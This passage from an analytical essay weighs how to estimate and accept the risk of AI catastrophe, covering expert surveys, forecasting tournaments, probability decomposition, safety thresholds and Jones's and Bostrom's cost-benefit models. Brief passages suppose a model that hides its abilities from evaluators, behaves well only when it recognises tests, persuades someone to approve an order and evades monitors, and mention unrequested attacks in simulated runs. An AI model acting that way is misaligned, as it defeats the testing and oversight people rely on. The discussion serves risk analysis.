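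Researchers could use the same models to test the claim that outsiders know too little. Company staff, former staff, academics and safety engineers from other industries would get the same access and the same number of weeks. If the outsiders found nearly as many flaws as the insiders, there would be little reason to accept conflicts of interest on a panel. If they found half as many, insiders would have to take part, at least as witnesses.

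Planted flaws can't show who is better at deciding whether a risk is worth taking, because there is no hidden right answer to find. To study those decisions, the organisers could give several panels the same file on an invented system like Marlin and tell each panel, at random, that its fee came from the developer, a rival or a charity worried about AI. If the verdicts varied with the stated source of the fee, the reviewers' stakes would be a large part of the problem. If panels given the same source disagreed as much as panels given different ones, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in how people estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

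## Whether experts can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

Even a panel with no stake in Marlin, the invented drug-discovery model, would have to estimate whether the model's chance of killing everyone was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or something else. The panel would have much less evidence than the physicists who reviewed the colliders. Those physicists could count similar collisions in nature and apply a theory that many earlier experiments had confirmed.

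The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use asteroids to show what a sound estimate needs in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. People have looked for precedents in the extinction of animal species and in the industrial revolution, but these are almost no help in judging whether developers could keep control of a machine more capable than they are. There is also no theory that predicts what a model will do in a new situation from its design and training.

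The risk from AI also depends on how people respond to it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their models controllable if only to sell them. A forecast can also prompt action that changes the outcome. If a 10% estimate frightened a government into strict precautions and nothing went wrong, nobody could tell whether the forecasters had been mistaken.

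### Surveys and the 2026 Delphi study

The easiest way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to ask many researchers for a figure. *How do we make uncertainty usable*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, reports that most AI researchers put at least a 5% chance on advanced AI causing human extinction or leaving humanity almost powerless. This is good evidence that the worry is common among people who know the field, but poor evidence of the risk itself. Training models gives researchers no practice at predicting wars, crimes or government policy, and worried people may be more likely to reply. Averaging many answers doesn't help much if the researchers all make the same mistake.

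A Delphi study is meant to improve experts' estimates by letting them learn from each other. They answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the method to AI developers, but warn that the techniques they borrow from other industries will not be enough for catastrophic risks.

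*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and participants rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

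If nothing changed, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at hacking. Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, were each at 11%. With those measures, the estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's fell from about 17% to 9%.

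These figures are less alarming than they look, because a harm could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. It qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some of the risks already cost more than that.

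Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%, although nearly all of them think the risk is small. Dividing 100 points among five boxes also gives experts no natural way to express a chance of 1 in 100,000, which may partly explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits, which make the study more useful for ranking dangers than for measuring them. The participants study AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and some volunteered, so the group may be more worried than experts in general. Participants may also have had different pragmatic measures in mind. They disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale, the estimate a review of Marlin would need.

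### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared specialists with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 it brought 169 of them together for several months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and offered money for persuading others. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that rewarding this may encourage groupthink when people have little evidence to draw on.

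In a forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. The participants argued for months, but "few minds were changed", according to the tournament's report, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote.

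*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The worried participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

A newer panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public answers questions regularly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that this panel, too, disagrees widely about how fast AI will change society. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for one estimate if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and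 another if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The last three rows of the table show the results from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Exercise | Harm | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% on average; 12% with pragmatic measures |
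| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Specialists 3%; superforecasters 0.38% |
| Group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Worried group 20%; sceptics 0.12% |
| Panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2030 | Specialists 0.08% if progress is slow; 1% if rapid |
| Panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | Specialists 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| Panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one AI-driven event | 2050 | Specialists 62%; superforecasters 70% |

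Much of the spread in the estimates comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study's 21.5% and the panel's 1% both refer to 2030, but they describe very different harms. Specialists and superforecasters nearly agree on the smaller harm in the last row. Both groups can picture a failed power grid or a large cyberattack, and have seen lesser versions of each. The disagreement in the group of 22 is much harder to explain, because its members had discussed the same catastrophe at length and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

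### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than expected on three standard tests, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of AI reaching that standard by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across the four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

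The specialists' better record on AI may not be a good reason to trust their higher estimates of risk. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and specialists were further off about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Specialists may have done better on AI only because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI did progress fast.

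The institute also found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term. A good short-term record is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of the chance of extinction to believe. Even on the short-term questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, so combining forecasts does help on questions that people can learn to answer.

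Forecasters in a separate survey did better on benchmarks. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The specialists on the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who accepts that link and underestimated progress in 2022 has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

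### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Yoshua Bengio proposed four statements for experts to judge, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change. The later statements also assume that the first is true. He combines their probabilities like this:

$$P_A \times [1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)] \times (1-P_D)$$

The middle part is the chance that B or C happens, or both. The table applies the formula to two invented experts.

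| Statement | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford | 30% | 80% |
| B. Someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal | 20% | 70% |
| C. Someone's instructions make it act independently with dangerous goals of its own | 10% | 60% |
| D. Existing defences prevent a catastrophe | 99% | 60% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.08% | 28% |

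The final figures differ by a factor of more than 300, and the disagreement over defences alone accounts for a factor of 40. So these two experts should study how well defences work, because they would learn little from arguing about when superhuman AI will arrive. They might not have realised this if each had given only a final figure.

The total is no better than the guesses behind it. The formula treats B and C as independent, though the same carelessness may make both more likely. It also leaves out every route to catastrophe that nobody listed, which makes the result too low. A sceptic can get a small number by splitting the story into more steps, since ten steps that each seem 80% likely multiply to only 11%. People can avoid this by judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

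In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied the probabilities of uncertain steps to get a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He also warns that averages mislead when each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The average for each step is 25.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 6.5%. But in three of the four possible combinations the true risk is 0.5% or less, so the risk is probably much lower than 6.5%. This describes the uncertainty fairly, but anyone calculating expected deaths still has to use 6.5%, because the combination with a 25% risk contributes nearly all of them.

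Engineers use diagrams called fault trees and event trees for this kind of calculation. Koessler and Schuett think these may be too simple for AI on their own, because a catastrophe could involve economics and politics as well as faulty parts. They suggest also asking experts how each event would change the likelihood of the others, which makes the model more realistic but harder for outsiders to follow. *Existential risk assessment*, a paper in an academic exchange about such methods, accepts that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argues that researchers could easily improve on both.

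### What capability tests can show

Tests on a real model provide firmer evidence than any of this, but about a narrower question. Testers who get a model to design a dangerous virus know that it can, while those who fail know only that they couldn't get it to do so with the methods and time they had.

Tests can also measure how often a model misbehaves, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it counted GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in simulated runs. If a model behaves well in all $n$ independent tests, then by a standard statistical rule its rate of misbehaviour is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean tests therefore support a limit of 1 in 100. Marlin's developer would need about 300,000 clean tests to support a limit of 1 in 100,000, and they would have to resemble the model's real work closely. The calculation would be worthless if the model recognised the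 tests and behaved well because of them.

Even with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per run, Marlin could misbehave about ten times a year if laboratories ran it a million times. To turn that into a chance of catastrophe, experts would still have to guess how often misbehaviour goes unnoticed and how often it gets out of hand, though they would be guessing about fewer steps than before.

Before training, reviewers could only extrapolate from the results of Marlin's predecessor. Extrapolation works best when abilities grow smoothly, and it would be least helpful for an ability that first appeared in the larger model.

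### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Suppose experts produce a careful argument that the risk from some system is 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)P(\text{not } A)$$

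Suppose the experts' report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is unsound. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is unsound, that possibility alone adds 1 in a million to the total. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

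A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

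Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations, any of which can fail. Marlin's developer might be 90% sure of its theory of why models deceive people, 90% sure that the theory fits Marlin, and 99% sure of its calculations. Multiplying these gives only an 80% chance that the whole argument is sound. If the universities' figure of 1 in 1,000 applies whenever it isn't, the overall risk is about 1 in 4,800, or roughly 20 times the company's estimate. (All of these inputs are invented.)

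According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on CERN's study of the black hole risk from its collider, once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Nobody can be that sure that they have made no mistake, so the extra zeros add no reassurance, though this doesn't mean the collider was dangerous.

Nearly every correction to an estimate of 1 in a billion raises it, because the estimate has hardly any room to fall. Estimates close to certainty are nearly always lowered instead. Someone who calculates a 99.9% chance of extinction, but allows a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 10% risk of extinction if it is, should settle on about 91%. Allowing for error barely changes estimates in the middle, and in an example from Ord and colleagues it moves 10% to 10.001%. The formula therefore most weakens claims that AI is almost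 certainly safe or almost certainly fatal.

More arguments can reduce the problem if they are independent. If two arguments each have a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, and the risk in the first example falls to about 2 in a billion. CERN gained a similar benefit when it could rely on both Hawking's theory and the evidence from white dwarfs. The three claims in Marlin's safety case could all fail together if Marlin can deceive the people who test it, even though they concern different things: its skills, its access to materials and the monitors. Marlin might hide its skills, talk someone into approving an order and evade the monitors.

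### The dispute over using such numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. They don't object to researchers making them, or to companies consulting them in private. But they argue that for a government to restrict what people may do legitimately, it has to give reasons those people can examine, and forecasters can't supply such reasons without past cases or a tested theory.

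They also doubt that a good track record could replace reasons for a forecast. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the exact probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overstates the chance of very rare events, yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to show this reliably under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens can receive an infinite penalty, so uncertain forecasters have an incentive to guess high. But a forecaster who understates a risk is penalized only if the event happens, and after an extinction no one would be left to score the forecast.

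Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high because of who makes them. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting it. If the estimates must be used, they would prefer trained forecasters' to AI specialists'. The tournament's results have since made that preference harder to defend, because superforecasters did worse on AI questions and no better overall. But participants' accuracy was not linked to how much they worried about long-term risks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that success in forecasting other events doesn't carry over to forecasting extinction.

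Price thinks people have to use rough numbers whenever they can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Price is partly right, because a regulator who refuses to estimate Marlin's risk still has to let the company train it or forbid it, and either decision implies some view of the danger. However, the engineers had designed the seals they were worried about, so they were better able to judge the risk than anyone forecasting superintelligence.

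Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, is by a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting site, who has a stake in the subject. It argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible" and that changes in them are informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the site's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. That is impressive, but the troop build-up was visible in satellite images, and the outcome was known within weeks.

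The same essay illustrates the benefits of numbers, partly through an error in its own example. It describes someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise that to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The mistake would have been hard to spot if the essay had used "very unlikely" and "somewhat worried" instead of numbers.

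The blog worldspiritsockpuppet adds that investors price the chance that a particular company will go bankrupt, even though they can't calculate it from repeated bankruptcies of that company. A commenter answers that traders lose money when they are wrong, which is much less true of AI researchers. Giving researchers a similar incentive would also be hard, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out.

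Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, so unreliable estimates lead them to reject limits on its development. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Price places most of the burden on people who dismiss the danger, so the same unreliability is a reason for caution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they confidently expect restrictions to increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating 3% as a measurement, but not for acting as if the risk were zero.

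### What would narrow the range

Repeating the surveys with the same kinds of people is unlikely to help much. The worried and the sceptical have already heard each other's arguments, and *A case for nuanced risk assessment* attributes much of their disagreement to different views of how the world works. They need evidence on questions where the two groups predict different answers.

Some evidence will come with time. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. If AI ever causes a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, specialists and superforecasters on the newer panel give a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Several such events would count against those who trust existing defences, particularly if the same weakness appeared each time. If AI became much more capable over a long period without any, that would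 count against the pessimists, though it would not rule out a rare disaster, for the same reason that the Moon's survival did not rule out a small risk from RHIC.

Researchers could gather other evidence much sooner. They could have teams use the latest models to attack copies of real hospital, power or laboratory systems, and count how often ordinary defenders stopped the attacks. Developers could publish every case in which a model got past its restrictions, along with the number of runs and how long it took someone to notice. Researchers could also plant flaws to measure how often evaluators miss a model that hides its abilities. These results would replace guesses about particular steps, including how well defences work, which the two invented experts disagreed about most.

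For the evidence to change anyone's mind, both sides would have to say beforehand which results would shift their estimates and by how much. An optimist who gives defences a 99% chance of working might agree to lower that to 80% if attackers won more than a tenth of the exercises. In the earlier example, that change would raise the optimist's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.08% to about 1.7%. If a pessimist agreed to raise the chance that defences work from 60% to 90% if attackers almost always lost, that result would lower the pessimist's overall estimate from 28% to 7%. Either result would bring the two estimates much closer together, but neither would come close to supporting a claim of 1 in a billion.

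## How large a risk could be worth taking

Even if the optimist and the pessimist agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough. One method is to fix a limit in advance, based on the limits governments already set for other hazards. Another is to compare the gains with the losses, as Posner did in dollars for the RHIC collider. The borrowed limits run from 1 in 100,000 down to far less than 1 in a billion billion, while comparisons of gains and losses can justify a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, and on one simple calculation a 97% chance.

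### A limit borrowed from radioactive waste

Kent took his limit from rules that the UK's National Radiological Protection Board published in 1992 for burying solid radioactive waste. The rules protect the people most exposed to a site, usually a few to a few hundred people. Their risk of serious harm must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the operator must keep looking for improvements until the risk is below 1 in a million. The risk from rare natural events is capped separately at 1 in a million. Kent sums this up as a ban on any risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people.

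To find the equivalent for a catastrophe that kills everyone, he keeps the expected deaths the same and spreads them over the 6 billion people then alive:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ a year}$$

The summary is a little strict, because the absolute cap for a site is ten times higher. Using that cap would give $10^{-14}$, but this difference is small compared with the other disagreements here.

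The Board also wanted people in the future to have at least as much protection as people today. Kent supposes that humanity could last for the billion years the Earth has left, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living 100 years. That makes $10^{17}$ future lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to $10^{-22}$ a year. He calls the calculation crude and concedes that it is hard to say who suffers the loss if those people never exist. He suggests that anyone unsure whether to count them ask whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Those who think it would not be can keep the limit of $10^{-15}$ a year.

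A borrowed limit may be a poor guide because it was a sensible compromise for a different activity. Under a stricter rule for waste sites, a country can still bury its waste, perhaps at a better site or behind thicker barriers, but a stricter rule for an AI system may mean not building it at all. Kent accepts part of this objection. A collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is worth one expected life, whereas a $10^{-15}$ risk to 8 billion people is an expected loss of 0.000008 lives. But RHIC's benefits are already included in his argument that nobody would have approved 120 certain deaths.

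Some people told Kent that individuals don't try to live as long as possible, since many enjoy dangerous pleasures, and that perhaps humanity shouldn't either. He thought this arguable, but he kept counting lives because more people share that value than any other, and nobody had proposed an alternative with similar support.

In practice, Kent's limit would ban every AI system that was not plainly harmless. The chance that experts have made a mistake is far larger than $10^{-15}$, so no developer could show that any other system met the limit. Some supporters of the limit may want such a ban, but a legislature should know that adopting the limit would have this effect.

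### Asteroids, airliners and reactors

People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an easier standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some doubt about whether it would, the risk of extinction from such an impact is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural one. A stricter version requires it to be very much smaller.

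Kent largely disagrees with the test, though he says many thoughtful people find it reasonable. Nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, he argues, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. Asteroids are not an inevitable danger either, since people are working on ways to deflect them. If they succeeded, the test would allow less risk from colliders, even though colliders had not changed. The test also lets total risk build up, as does any test that judges projects one at a time.

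The stricter version has a precedent in nuclear power. Wasil and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. For the asteroid risk, 0.1% would be about 1 in a trillion a year.

Price's admittedly crude benchmark is the 1-in-10-million risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each new frontier model counts as one, ten models a year carry a total risk of 1 in a million. If each use of a model counts, one catastrophe would be expected for every 10 million uses. Passengers also choose to fly, and a crash kills hundreds of people at most. If a serious accident kills 100 people, scaling by the number of deaths, as Kent did, turns 1 in 10 million into about $10^{-15}$ per flight, much the same figure as for radioactive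 waste.

The example thresholds that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI are much looser. They would allow a 1-in-100,000 chance of AI escaping human control, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a widespread increase in discrimination, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-driven economic shock. AI escaping human control might kill everyone, yet its limit is only 100 times stricter than the limit for an economic shock. This may be partly because ordinary safety standards don't separate catastrophes from smaller fatal accidents. An international standard for electronic safety equipment, which they cite, puts every accident with more than one death in its worst class, and engineers who design such equipment don't need to distinguish ten deaths from 8 billion.

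| Basis of the limit | Highest risk allowed | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive waste, counting future generations | $10^{-22}$ a year | under a trillionth a year |
| Radioactive waste, counting people now alive | $10^{-15}$ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Aviation | 1 in 10 million per "flight" | 800 per "flight" |
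| Illustrative threshold for loss of control | 1 in 100,000, over no stated period | 80,000 |

### When the gains outweigh the danger

None of these limits depends on what the system would do for people if it worked. A comparison of gains and losses starts there. Let $U_0$ be people's total welfare if nobody ever builds the system and $U_1$ their welfare if somebody builds it and all goes well. Extinction counts as zero, and its probability is $p$. Building gives $U_1$ with probability $1-p$ and nothing otherwise, so it beats never building when $(1-p)U_1 > U_0$, or

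$$p < 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_1}$$

If welfare is 100 without the system and 120 with it, the highest acceptable risk is about 17%. If the system raises welfare only to 101, the highest acceptable risk is about 1%. Marlin, the hypothetical drug-discovery model, would save a million lives in a world of 8 billion, which raises welfare by about 1 part in 8,000 if every life counts equally. The highest acceptable risk is then about 1 in 8,000. The company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is below that limit and the universities' estimate of 1 in 1,000 is above it, so the two estimates lead to the same conclusions as they did when we compared expected deaths.

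The acceptable risk depends heavily on the alternative. If a less capable system with no risk of extinction could raise welfare to 115, the dangerous system would only improve it from 115 to 120, and the acceptable risk would fall from 17% to about 4%. Developers who count benefits that safer AI could also achieve are exaggerating the risk that a superintelligence could justify.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

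*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this reasoning to an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the value Americans put on their own lives. They behave as though a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

In his simpler model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10%, compared with about 2% a year in recent American history, and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Society can stop at any point and keep its gains. It should continue for another year as long as

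$$\frac{\text{value of a year of life}}{\text{yearly consumption}} < \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{yearly risk}}$$

If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is 6 today, so it makes sense to start. But the left-hand side rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should never start. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

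How soon people should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When $\gamma$ is 2, welfare has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, an average American's welfare today is 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. The table shows his results for a yearly risk of 1%.

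| Value of $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In Jones's second model, humanity faces the risk once, at the start, instead of every year. If humanity survives, the economy either grows at 10% a year for ever or delivers infinite wealth at once. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The figures below are the highest risks worth taking, again compared with never using the AI.

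| Value of $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With $\gamma$ at 2, infinite wealth barely justifies more risk than 10% growth does, partly because it would raise welfare only from 6 to 7. By the break-even formula, that gain would justify a risk of about 14%, but ordinary growth would slowly carry people towards 7 anyway, and allowing for that halves the figure to 7.1%. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, the model implies that infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and notes that much of economics uses values of $\gamma$ above 1.

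Longer lives change the results so much because their value isn't capped in the way the value of wealth is. They also reduce the ordinary risk of death, which Jones's model measures on the same scale as extinction. To one person, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as dangerous as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than this comparison implies, and they would want lower limits on risk than his.

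The model assumes, but does not show, that AI would double life expectancy. With $\gamma$ at 2, this assumption raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. If narrower systems such as Marlin could provide much of the same medical progress, most of the increase would disappear.

### The choice to wait

Society can also build the system later, after more safety research. Suppose that waiting cuts the chance of extinction from $p_1$ to $p_2$ but loses a fraction $d$ of the welfare $U_1$. Waiting gives $(1-p_2)(1-d)U_1$, while building now gives $(1-p_1)U_1$, so waiting is better when

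$$p_1 - p_2 > d(1-p_2)$$

Suppose the system that raises welfare from 100 to 120 has a 5% risk now and would have a 2% risk after another year of work. The delay loses a tenth of the gain, or 2 points out of 120, so $d$ is about 1.7%. Building now gives 95% of 120, or 114, while waiting gives 98% of 118, or about 115.6. Building now would therefore be a mistake, even though the 5% risk is well below the break-even level of 17%. If a year's work could only reduce the risk to 4%, waiting would give about 113.3, and building now would be better.

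The best decision in the first case is "not yet", which a reviewer who can answer only yes or no could not give. The formula also assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime.

Results about pauses can be fragile. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to let society pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the code behind the table of best pauses could return an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best for some of the values tested.

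### Bostrom's heart patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

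His simplest calculation uses life expectancy alone. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below

$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This is the break-even formula with years of life as the measure of welfare. The figure is so high because 1,400 years counts as 35 times as good as 40. If people thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, the limit would be 50%. If welfare were still measured in years but a superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

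Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The cautious version counts each year of life 3% less than the year before and assumes that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. It also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

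| Risk if launched now | Best delay, counting years of life only | Best delay, cautious version | Risk at launch, cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Even in the cautious version, the system would launch with about a 1-in-5 chance of killing everyone. Faster safety research makes the final risk much lower. If research halves the risk each year, a system that starts at 50% would launch after 3.6 years with a risk of about 4%.

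A later version divides the wait into the time before anyone can build a superintelligence and a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore often favours hurrying to build it and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with the proposed rule, which requires the review before training. Bostrom's advice is reasonable only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it. The breaches at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that developers could not yet count on containing even much weaker systems.

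He also adds a series of imperfect safety tests, in which a riskier system is more likely to fail. A policy that responds to the results then does better than a fixed launch date. In one of his scenarios, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years, because good results make a long delay unnecessary, though the average risk rises slightly. This is a good argument for letting reviewers return to a project several times.

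Bostrom says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. He does warn that a pause could come too early, drive work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of speed anyway, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but that it made sense to examine one part of a complicated question at a time.

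### Future generations

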